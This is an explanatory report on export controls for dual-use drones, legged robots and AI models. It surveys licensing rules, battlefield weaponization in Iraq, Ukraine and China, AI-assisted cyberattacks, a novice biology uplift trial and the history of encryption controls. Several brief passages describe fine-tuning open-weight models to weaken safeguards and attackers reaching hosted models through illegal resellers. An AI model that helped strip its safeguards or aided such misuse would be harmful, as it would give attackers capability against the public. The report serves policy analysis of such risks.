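# Controlling the weaponization of civilian robots and open AI models: the record of export controls and end-use limits

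## What the controls are and what they are meant to stop

Many products made for civilian work can also serve as weapons. A four-legged robot about the size of a large dog can climb the stairs of a power station, photograph its gauges and listen for a failing pump. The same robot becomes a gun platform when a rifle is mounted on its back, with no change to its legs, batteries or cameras. Small camera drones raise the same problem, as do AI models, which can write software, interpret images or help steer a vehicle. Governments have mostly responded with export controls, which are laws that require official permission before an item, a file or know-how goes to a foreign country or person. Some makers have added their own limits in the product's software or the contract of sale.

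Such products, programs and know-how are legally called dual-use items. The EU definition, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, covers items, software and technology with both civil and military uses. China's definition is wider, because the National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) also includes anything that may "contribute to an increase in military potential". Read literally, both definitions cover lorries, boots and laptops, so they restrict little until narrower rules specify particular items, buyers or uses.

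Weaponization means adapting a product made for civilian use so that it can injure, destroy or attack. The buyer usually does this after the sale, where the seller cannot see it. An official deciding whether to approve the export therefore has to guess whether the buyer will adapt the product later.

### States, armed groups and individuals

Three kinds of user might want to weaponize a civilian product, and they need very different quantities. The armies fighting in Ukraine have used millions of small drones, while an armed group can do a lot with a few dozen and a lone attacker needs only one.

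A control's effect depends largely on how many robots the user needs. Any control that raises prices or slows deliveries affects an army that buys by the million, even if some shipments get through. But a state can also set up front companies, buy from a friendly government or build its own factories, so the shortage may not last. An armed group has fewer of those options, though a few dozen drones fit in a van, and a control that stops nine shipments in ten may still let through all the group wants. A lone attacker can often buy at home, where export controls don't apply, which leaves domestic law, the maker's terms of sale and any limits built into the product. The same control can work against one of these users and fail against another, so any assessment of it needs to specify the user.

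The official purposes of the controls mainly concern states. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international group on conventional arms and dual-use goods, exists to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of them and also aims to keep them from terrorists. It was not designed to stop an individual from buying a drone in a local shop.

### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the US rules on dual-use items, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* breaks the procedure into 29 steps, which rest on five questions. If an American company wants to sell a walking robot to an electricity company abroad, the questions are what the robot is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

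The company starts by classifying the robot, comparing its technical features with the entries on the US Commerce Control List. It can do this alone or ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has a duty to answer, and a wrong classification does not excuse a violation. Items that match no entry are labelled EAR99. These are largely low-technology consumer goods, which BIS says often need no licence.

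If the robot does match an entry, the entry lists the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The company then checks the destination on the Country Chart, a table showing which reasons for control apply to each country. An X in the relevant cell means that the export needs a licence, unless it qualifies for a standing exemption, called a licence exception. The same robot may therefore need a licence for one country but not for its neighbour. A few destinations, including Iran and North Korea, have their own stricter rules.

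The company next checks the end user and end use, even for EAR99 items. It compares the buyer against lists of restricted parties, including the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. It also watches for what BIS calls red flags, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business, a customer who declines installation already included in the price, or equipment set for 120 volts going to a country that uses 220. A red flag creates a duty to inquire. Without one, the company may generally take the customer's word, so long as it does not "self-blind", for example by having sales staff steer customers away from discussing the end user or end use.

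A buyer who lies carefully and places a plausible order can get past these controls, but sellers who miss the warning signs can face heavy penalties. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) recounts the case of Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software. One of its Chinese customers was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List, and BIS held that Cadence had "reason to know" it. Cadence kept exporting to a related buyer even after its lawyers had spotted the connection. It pleaded guilty in 2025 and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million.

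An exporter who needs a licence applies with evidence about the buyer and the intended use. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) gives Chinese officials 45 working days to decide an ordinary application, not counting time spent on site visits or expert opinions. China's basic licence covers one export of a specific item to one end user and lasts at most a year. The EU's individual authorisation also covers one end user and lasts up to two years, according to EUR-Lex's official summary of the EU rules, *Dual use export controls*. Exporters in all three systems must keep their records for at least five years.

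Record-keeping is the last of the 29 American steps, but a legally sold item can still pass to a forbidden user or use long after delivery, which is known as diversion. Chinese rules address diversion more explicitly. The exporter must report shipping, arrival, installation and use, the end user must promise not to pass the item on without permission, and a buyer who will not cooperate with verification can be put on a watchlist. How often anyone checks depends on staffing. BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 fiscal year and, as Miller & Chevalier report, began hiring agents and overseas officers.

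### Lists, end uses and catch-alls

That procedure uses two kinds of rule. A control list requires a licence to export an item to certain countries if its performance passes a technical limit, even if the buyer is harmless. An end-use control restricts exports based on the buyer or the intended use, regardless of the item's performance.

A US rule of November 2026 is a pure example of the second kind. BIS (2026) issued it to stop firms from getting round limits on advanced AI chips by using the chips remotely. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips for a data centre now need a licence if the centre provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule can apply even if the chips stay in a third country, because it depends on who the data centre's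 customers are.

A catch-all rule is an end-use control that reaches items on no list at all, when the exporter knows of a forbidden use or the government has told the exporter of one. Its scope varies a good deal between systems:

- In the US, the classic version applies when an exporter knows that an otherwise licence-free item is for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles to deliver them, in named countries.
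- The EU version adds military end-use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods that left the EU illegally. An exporter who is aware of such a use must notify the national authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.
- In China the test is whether the exporter knows, should know or has heard from the authorities that an item may endanger "national security or interest", contribute to weapons of mass destruction or serve terrorism.

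These rules only partly cover a robot fitted with a rifle. If the robot is on no control list, the classic US catch-all does not cover it, because a rifle is not a weapon of mass destruction, though other US rules on particular users and countries might. The EU's definition of "military end-use" covers three things: building the item into military equipment, using it as a tool to make such equipment, and sending it unfinished to an arms plant. Mounting a rifle on the robot arguably builds it into military equipment, but sending it ahead unarmed to look round a corner probably does not. The EU catch-all does not cover a sale to an armed group in a country without an embargo, although each member state may restrict unlisted items on grounds of public security, including the prevention of terrorism.

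China's wording comes closest to covering the case, and it matters because most of the world's small drones come from China. The phrase "national security or interest" is also loose enough to cover nearly anything officials want it to. All three versions are weak because they depend on what the exporter knows or hears from officials, and an online shop that sells thousands of drones a week knows almost nothing about each buyer.

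### The main regimes

Two international groupings write control lists that their members apply through national law. The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the Cold War body through which Western states kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. It has 42 members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and every EU country except Cyprus. Russia and Ukraine are also members, but China is not. Members report certain transfers and refusals to each other every six months, but each decides its own licences. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the grouping as a voluntary association with no formal mechanism to enforce compliance.

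Wassenaar decisions also need consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a change. Technical work has still continued. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records updated entries for lasers and for imaging sensors and cameras, and the removal of certain temperature sensors that members no longer consider militarily significant.

The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its scope later widened to missiles that could carry chemical or biological weapons. The MTCR lists 35 partners, including Russia and India, and describes itself as an informal political understanding with no legal obligations or verification system. China is not a partner but agreed in 1992 to adhere to the regime, according to the Center for Arms Control and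 Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017). The regime covers drones, but its strictest category starts at those that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, far beyond any hobby drone. Since 2003 its guidelines have required partners to have catch-all controls.

National and EU rules, unlike these groupings, are binding law. The US regulations also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content, and some goods made abroad with US technology. In June 2026 BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million on the German company Bosch over sensors and software produced in Germany, because the company knew that the Chinese firm Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users.

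EU Regulation 2021/821 applies in all 27 member states and gives the voluntary lists legal force in Europe. National authorities issue the licences. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the September 2026 update to the EU list followed 2025 decisions by Wassenaar and two similar groups, one for nuclear items and one for chemical and biological items.

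China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020. The 2024 regulation took effect in December of that year and replaced separate rules for nuclear, missile and biological items with one system under the Ministry of Commerce. The ministry can place temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years at a time. It can also apply the rules to goods made abroad with specified Chinese items or technology, much as the US does for goods made with American items or technology.

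These powers also serve purposes other than controlling weapons. In April 2025 China barred exports of dual-use items to 16 US entities. It later suspended the measures, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links the extension to trade talks with Washington. Also on 9 November, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend US restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS had designed the rule to address diversion, and had first suspended it because of the same negotiations. Governments can therefore suspend a measure against risky buyers for reasons that have little to do with those buyers.

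### Open-weight and hosted models

AI models are hard to control with a system designed for shipments. A model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of a modest amount of code and a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which the developer sets through training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

The developer of a hosted model, such as ChatGPT, keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people send requests over the internet. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model that a developer has posted, such as Meta's Llama models and many of Alibaba's Qwen models.

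The company behind a hosted model can see requests, refuse some of them and close accounts, and a government that wants something changed can contact that one company. None of this applies to an open-weight model once it has been downloaded. The user can copy it at almost no cost and can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further, to add abilities or weaken its safeguards. A state, an armed group and a lone attacker each need only one copy, so they no longer differ in the quantity they need, only in computing hardware and skill.

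Borders are also less of a barrier for AI models. People abroad can get answers from a hosted model while its weights stay in the country, and anyone with an internet connection, in any country, can download an open-weight model in full. The EU regulation already counts making software available electronically to people outside the Union as an export, but exclusions for published material, such as the US published exclusion, exempt most free downloads from licensing.

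### The order of the work

Designing or judging such a control raises several questions, in a rough order. The first is how people turn civilian drones, robots and AI models into weapons, and which step is scarce, since restricting something abundant achieves little. The second is whether the item can still be restricted at all. The longest test of this is the fight over encryption software, from the 1970s to 2000. If the item can be restricted, someone has to write technical limits that cover the dangerous version but not the ordinary one, and someone has to check buyers and uses, as drone makers and governments have tried to do during the war in Ukraine.

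Published files need separate treatment, as does the bluntest control, an order to a single company. The US government used such an order in June 2026 to have a model withdrawn. Where licensing does not apply, the remaining controls are limits built into the product, makers' pledges, terms of sale and laws that bind the user directly. The last step is to trace where the goods went and work out whether the control made any difference.

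## How civilian drones, robots and AI models have been turned into weapons

Turning a civilian product into a weapon takes several steps. Somebody has to get the machine or file, add whatever does the damage, learn to use the two together and get the result to a target. Most of these steps are easy for most people who try them, but usually one is hard, and this scarce step limits what the others can achieve. For example, an armed group with a hundred drones but no explosives can use the drones to watch a target but not to bomb it.

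Evidence about what users ran short of is rarer than footage of the weapons they built. Drones are the best documented, because armies and armed groups have flown adapted ones in combat for ten years. Legged robots have appeared mostly in exercises, at trade shows and in online videos. The evidence on AI models falls somewhere between the two.

### Islamic State's quadcopters

Islamic State, the jihadist group that once ruled much of northern Iraq and eastern Syria, used hobby drones for filming and scouting before it used them to kill. In October 2016 a drone that the group had booby-trapped exploded and killed two Kurdish fighters who had recovered it. By early 2017, during the battle for Mosul, the group was dropping small munitions from shop-bought quadcopters. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that May that the Iraqi advance had nearly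 halted when about 70 drones flew within 24 hours. The coalition had all the fighter jets it wanted over the city, but they were not much use against such small drones.

In a 2018 study of the programme, Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point described how the group bought drones and components through front companies and from sellers in several countries. Lost quadcopters were cheap to replace. The group could also get explosives without much difficulty because it ran its own munitions workshops. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, found in late 2016 that these workshops followed common standards and produced munitions in large quantities.

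Islamic State's drone attacks dwindled after Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July 2017 and Kurdish-led forces took Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital, that October. The group had lost the territory where it made munitions and trained crews, while shops around the world still sold the same quadcopters. Better Iraqi jammers and coalition aircraft hunting the drone crews may also have reduced the attacks, but the drones themselves seem to have been the easiest part to obtain.

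A lone attacker can buy the same quadcopter, but explosives are harder to get. Lone attackers have no munitions workshop, and most countries already restrict explosives far more tightly than drones.

### Drones by the million in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 turned this improvisation into an industry. Both armies began with the kind of camera drones wedding photographers use, flying them to scout and drop grenades. They then moved to FPV (first-person view) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through the onboard camera, usually straight into the target. Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. In 2026 Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency contracted for 300% more drones of all types than in the year before, according to official figures in h.ua's Ukrainian news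 digest *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026). Taken literally, that is four times as many, though the figure covers drones contracted, not delivered.

Drones now cause most of the casualties in the war in Ukraine. *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of Russians killed or severely wounded up to late October. Drones accounted for 32,739, or about 70%, of the 46,230 Russian soldiers whom Ukraine's General Staff listed as killed or irrecoverably wounded in September. They also cause the vast majority of Ukrainian casualties. The zone in which drones can kill reaches 20 kilometres, and Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults.

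These figures come from only one side of the war. The same total appears in ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), but ArmyInform is the Ukrainian military's news agency. The ministry says that the army's Delta system holds video of every strike and that Brave1, a state defence-technology body, verifies each one. Units earn points for verified strikes and exchange them for more drones and other equipment, which encourages them to film everything but also to claim doubtful hits. Still, the September share is plausible. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones were responsible for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

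The monthly counts also suggest that Ukraine was not held back by a shortage of airframes. From January to September 2026 they ranged from 26,204 (February) to 33,989 (March) with no upward trend, in a year when the agency ordered four times as many drones. There are other possible explanations, since deliveries lag behind contracts, many drones target vehicles or other drones, and soldiers learn to hide. But the pattern fits another of Watling and Reynolds's findings, that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the stretch of front and the pilot's skill. An army with that failure rate may gain more from skilled pilots than from more airframes.

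Ukrainian and Russian workshops assemble most FPV drones themselves, from motors, batteries and electronics that come largely from China. An armed group that needs fifty sets of parts can order them online, but an army that needs millions cannot replace the Chinese supply quickly. Bulk parts are therefore a bottleneck for the army, at least until it builds its own factories, and efforts to cut off the supply have tested that dependence.

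### Armed robot dogs

The first armed robot dogs were closer to stunts than to weapons. In February 2021 the New York art collective MSCHF put a paintball gun on Spot, the four-legged robot that the American company Boston Dynamics sells for inspection work, and let strangers steer it over the internet. Boston Dynamics objected. That October the Philadelphia company Ghost Robotics displayed a more serious version at a US Army trade show, its Vision 60 robot mounted with another firm's remotely operated rifle. In 2022 a Russian hoverbike designer's video of a small robot dog firing a submachine gun in the snow spread worldwide. The recoil visibly pushed the dog about. At an arms fair near Moscow that August, an exhibitor showed a robot dog carrying a rocket launcher. The dog was covered with a black cloth, but viewers soon recognised it as a model that the Chinese company Unitree Robotics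 sold online.

Armies then took up the idea, China's most publicly. In June 2024, *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* (Shane, 2024) reported that American lawmakers wanted the US military to examine the threat. Since 2024 the Chinese army has fielded modified Unitree Go2 dogs and larger "Robot Wolves" in all the major formations of its Western Theatre Command, which covers the Himalayan border with India, according to *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, a study from Shiv Nadar University in India. Chinese state television has shown infantry advancing beside wolves that carry rifles or portable rocket launchers, and DefenseMirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves* describes one such exercise by the 76th Group Army. By March 2026 the footage showed the robots working as a coordinated group, according to eWeek's *China Unveils Rifle-Armed Robot Dog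 'Wolf Packs' for AI Warfare* (2026). The Washington think tank FDD (2026), which is hawkish on China, adds that the army is testing the robots for scouting, breaching obstacles and carrying supplies, and that they draw on advances in commercial robotics.

Chinese and Mongolian troops finished a week of joint drills on 6 June 2026 in Inner Mongolia, a region of China, though some later coverage placed the drills in Mongolia. CGTN's *Chinese troops showcase unmanned systems in joint drills with Mongolia* (2026) mentions armed "robotic wolves" in the live-fire exercise, but it is hard to say whose robots they were. *中蒙“草原伙伴-2026”陆军联合训练见闻* (杜 and 王, 2026), in the army's newspaper, describes the wolves and drones giving covering fire while a mixed team of snipers moved into position. *中蒙“草原伙伴-2026”陆军联训提升联合遂行任务能力* (杜, 孙 and colleagues, 2026) quotes a defence ministry spokesman on another part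 of the training, in which opposing teams fought with lasers instead of ammunition.

None of these Chinese accounts names the maker. The claim that the robot was an armed version of Unitree's As2-W, which has wheels on the ends of its legs, comes from Udinmwen (2026), *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*. This article on the technology site TechRadar also puts the drills in the wrong country. At least one other Chinese company makes a "Robot Wolf". The claim may be right, but the evidence is too weak to support a case against Unitree.

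Unitree's designs have spread abroad, though. At an exercise near Abu Dhabi that ended in February 2026, Emirati and Azerbaijani soldiers cleared buildings with the support of at least five robots. The defence publisher Janes said the robots looked identical to Unitree's B2.

All of these are demonstrations. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, Reuters, August 2026) reported that walking robots were not yet widely deployed on battlefields. In war, soldiers have mainly used them to look round corners, as Israeli troops did in Gaza and a Ukrainian brigade did in 2024. Humanoids are further behind. *Хятад хүн дүрст роботуудыг цэргийн зориулалтаар ашиглах туршилтаа эрчимжүүлж байна* (2026), from Mongolia's public broadcaster МҮОНРТ, reported that Chinese military institutes were working on humanoids for urban fighting, but that power consumption and stability remained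 problems and there was no evidence of armed humanoids in real operations. When a video of armed Unitree humanoids spread in many languages, the German broadcaster DW showed that it was AI-generated, partly by pointing out that a magazine vanished from a robot's rifle two seconds after the robot had reloaded.

Robot Today's *FUTURE WARFARE* reports that Ukraine fielded 15,000 ground robots in 2025 and that one of them held a front-line position for 45 days, though this trade site's numbers deserve some caution. Most of these robots run on wheels or tracks. Ukraine's army experiments widely but has so far found little use for legged robots, which suggests that mounting a rifle on a robot dog is easy and that endurance, cost and reliability limit its use as a weapon.

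### Where Unitree's robots came from

Martina's investigation traces one of these machines back to the research behind it. Between 2010 and 2020 the US Army funded an alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories to improve military robots. In 2016 researchers in the alliance at the University of Pennsylvania replaced heavy central gearboxes with motors in a robot's legs, which made it better at sensing and responding to the ground. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also funded by the Pentagon, built on this design and presented a small, strong robot called Mini Cheetah in 2019.

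The researchers published their findings openly. Ben Katz, who worked on Mini Cheetah, described its actuators (the motor units that act as muscles) in a master's thesis. Within six months he found Chinese companies selling copies on the online marketplace AliExpress. Wang Xingxing cited the American work in his own thesis in 2016, the year he founded Unitree. Katz told Reuters that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". Unitree says on its website that it developed its motors and controllers independently. Joao Ramos, another researcher from the MIT laboratory, credits the company with the engineering that made a mass-produced robot possible.

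Unitree did nothing underhanded, and none of the American researchers who spoke to Reuters wanted to keep such work secret. A licence requirement on finished robots would not have covered the transfer, which consisted of a thesis and some papers. Export controls probably could not have covered it either, unless they extended to university publishing.

The Chinese company Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots and 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and its Go2 costs $1,600. The American company Ghost Robotics, which one of the Pennsylvania researchers founded, has shipped about 1,000 Vision 60s in all, at more than $165,000 each. In September 2023, US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 in an exercise. The same month, the US Army obtained a waiver to buy two Go2s, saying it could not get enough American robots of satisfactory quality. Reuters could not establish whether the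 Army bought them. In June 2026, the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies. Unitree says its robots are for civilian use, and it joined American companies in a 2022 pledge not to weaponize them.

Motors and magnets are the bottleneck in mass-producing walking robots, and China controls most of the supply. Ghost Robotics moved its motor supply from China to South Korea two years ago but still struggles to do without Chinese magnets. Beijing could use its control of these parts to restrain other countries' robot makers, but Washington can't restrain Unitree this way.

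### AI models in military work

An AI model can injure people only by contributing planning, aim or know-how to something else, so the important question is what the user still has to do.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had fine-tuned an early version of Meta's Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. It was the first case of this kind to draw wide attention. The resulting model, ChatBIT, was meant to answer questions about intelligence and support decisions. Its developers rated it about 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 on their own tests. Meta called the use unauthorised and the Llama version outdated. No public evidence showed ChatBIT in operational use, but a small team had been able to build it without anyone's permission, using a free model and a modest dataset.

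American open-weight models soon mattered less. The Chinese company DeepSeek released strong open-weight models around the start of 2025, and that October Reuters found a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that named DeepSeek, compared with one that named Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had already shown a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. A tender proves an intention to buy, not that a system worked or reached a unit. But the tenders do establish that Chinese officers can get a capable language model made in China. Computing power is harder to get, and the same Reuters review found Chinese military bodies still looking for advanced American chips.

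Image-recognition models are used in combat. Joseph Redmon and colleagues released YOLO, a fast program for spotting objects in pictures, in the mid-2010s, and other developers have built on it. In 2020 Redmon said he had stopped computer-vision research partly because of its military applications. Drone makers in Ukraine use similar models to keep drones on target in the last stretch of flight, when jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the hit rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Her figures rely heavily on people who build or use the systems, so the true gain may well be smaller.

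If she is even partly right, this kind of software eases the shortage of skilled pilots, which is a reason to take it more seriously than ChatBIT. The models are free and run on small computing boards that manufacturers sell for robots and industrial cameras, but users need footage of real targets to train them. By the end of 2024, one Ukrainian system had collected two million hours of battlefield video, and an armed group starting from nothing would have less to work with.

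### Cyberattacks and the biology trial

Attackers already use open models in cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Attackers take automated hacking software that security testers built for legitimate work and run it with cheap open models, or with hosted models they access through illegal resellers. These attacks are faster and more thorough than a person's and cost little to run.

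The agency also stressed that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave a typical attacker no ability they could not have gained otherwise, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of the attacks. For now, the attacks are noisy and so easy to detect. In 2025 the NCSC had judged it almost certain that most threat groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models, and that forecast looks right so far. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising a threat report by the AI company Anthropic, describes unsophisticated attackers working at the level of much more skilled ones. Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, so its report does not cover attackers who run open ones.

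A lack of skill once kept many people from turning civilian technology into weapons. Such skill is becoming less scarce, but in laboratory biology it was still scarce in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory to work on tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

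Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Those who used the models more did no better on the one task where the team could check this. The models often gave the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the task that needed exact ones.

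This is less reassuring than it sounds. There were only nine completions across the two groups, so a significant difference was very unlikely. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and it later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The team estimated from all the tasks combined that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models tested are also about a year and a half old, and today's are much stronger.

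However, the trial spared its participants some of the hardest work. The team supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and split the project into tasks. An actual attacker would have to manage all of that alone. The most likely reason for the gap between hacking and biology is that a cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, where the model can do the work itself, while in a laboratory a person still has to do delicate work by hand.

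A scarce step helps a regulator only if the regulator can control it, and licensing cannot control a pilot's reflexes. In the table, "nothing" means that no recorded shortage held users back.

| Path to a weapon | User | What is plentiful | Scarce step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop-bought quadcopters | Armed group | Airframes; explosives, while it held territory | Trained operators and a safe place to work | Combat in Iraq and Syria, 2016 to 2017 |
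| Shop-bought quadcopters | Lone attacker | Airframes | Explosives | Inference from existing law on explosives |
| FPV drones by the million | Army | Airframes, once parts arrive | Parts in bulk, and skilled operators | Combat in Ukraine |
| Armed legged robots | Army | Published designs, rifles | Motors and magnets outside China; endurance and reliability everywhere | Exercises and displays |
| Language models for staff work | Army | Model weights | Nothing for small models; computing power for large ones | Research papers and tenders |
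| Image recognition in drones | Army | Open models, small computing boards | Footage of real targets | Combat in Ukraine |
| AI-driven hacking | Criminals and states | Open models, hacking software | Nothing, if the target neglects basic security | Real attacks, autumn 2026 |
| AI help with biology | Novice | Written know-how | Hands-on skill, and probably materials | Randomized trial, mid-2025 models |

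## Judging whether an item can still be controlled: the record on encryption

Whether a government can keep a scarce step scarce depends mostly on four things, which an official can check before drafting any rule:

- The number of makers. A licensing office can watch five companies in two friendly countries, but not five hundred in thirty.
- Foreign availability, meaning the ready supply of a comparable item from makers outside the controlling country. A refusal achieves little if the buyer can order the same thing from somebody else. Much depends on the word "comparable", since a foreign product may exist and still be worse or harder to use.
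- The cost of copying. Someone who smuggles out one jet engine has one jet engine, while someone who smuggles out one program can supply the whole world.
- The size of the civilian market. Every harmless sale that a control blocks costs somebody money, and sellers who lose enough of it will lobby. A big market also hides the few dangerous buyers among millions of ordinary ones.

US controls on encryption, which ran from the start of the Cold War until 2000, provide the longest record for checking these tests. Encryption passed all four in 1950 but had failed most of them by 1999.

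### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. After the Second World War, hardly anyone outside government needed it. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes a market in which a few companies made cipher machines and governments were their best customers. The United States put all encryption on its Munitions List, with tanks and missiles. The State Department licensed each sale on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. An exporter had to name the final customer, which a company selling through shops could not do, and then wait weeks or months. The munitions law did not require anyone to consider whether refusing a license would keep encryption from the buyer.

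The number of encryption makers began to grow in the 1970s. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an IBM cipher with a published design, so any competent company could build it. Academics including Whitfield Diffie invented public-key encryption, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. The NSA hoped for legal limits on such research but got only a voluntary scheme for reviewing papers.

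Products were easier to restrict than papers. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and a second, stronger version for the home market cost money to sell and support. Export rules therefore also affected what Americans used. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by an expert committee at Congress's request, gives the web browser Netscape Navigator as an example. Americans could buy a boxed copy with strong encryption or download a weak version that was legal to export. Most chose the download because it was easier.

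### How long a key lasts

The munitions rules loosened in steps from 1983, and the important step for ordinary software came in 1992. The NSA and the Commerce Department struck a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Mass-market programs could leave the country after a quick review if they used one of two approved ciphers with a key of no more than 40 bits. A bit is a single 0 or 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The deal also capped the public-key step, in which two computers agree on the secret key, at 512 bits. (Public-key numbers need to be much longer for the same strength.)

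The National Research Council committee found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and attributed it to political compromise. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA broke a message from Netscape's order form, encrypted with a 40-bit key, in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The next January, an MIT student broke 40-bit encryption in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer.

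DES has 56-bit keys, which officials maintained were impractical to break. At a congressional hearing in June 1997, the FBI's director asked how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need to break one message. The NSA's deputy director answered that 64 bits would take 7,000 years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to refute such claims. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), the machine cost about $210,000 and used an ordinary PC to control some 1,500 custom chips, each trying one key after another. In July 1998 it won a public code-breaking contest in 56 hours. Earlier that year, a volunteer network of thousands of computers had needed 39 days. Clayton, who keeps a list of such records at Cambridge, puts the network's average speed at 19 billion keys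 a second.

EFF's machine averaged 88.8 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying all 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys takes 12.4 seconds. A 56-bit key has sixteen more bits, so the search takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long, about 811,000 seconds.

| Key length | Where the figure comes from | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | US limit for exported mass-market software, 1992 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
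| 56 bits | DES; US export allowance from 1997 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.4 days |
| 64 bits | Wassenaar limit for mass-market products, 1998 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | What customers wanted by the late 1990s | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^20 years |

On average, the right key is found after trying half the possible keys. EFF was luckier and found its contest key after trying a quarter of them. Faulty chips could make the machine up to three times slower on some problems.

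EFF estimated that twice the money would buy twice the speed, so a $3 million machine would have tried every 64-bit key in under six months. The comparison with 7,000 years on a Cray is slightly unfair, because a Cray is a general-purpose computer and EFF's chips could only test DES keys, but an intelligence service would buy the chips. A limit on key length therefore determines how much an eavesdropper must spend to break the encryption, and that cost falls every year while the limit stays the same.

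### Keys held by a third party

The Clinton administration responded by allowing stronger encryption only if someone other than the user could decrypt it. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip for telephones. The chip had an 80-bit key, and federal agencies would hold a copy. Industry and civil liberties groups objected, and in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the system. Few people bought the chip.

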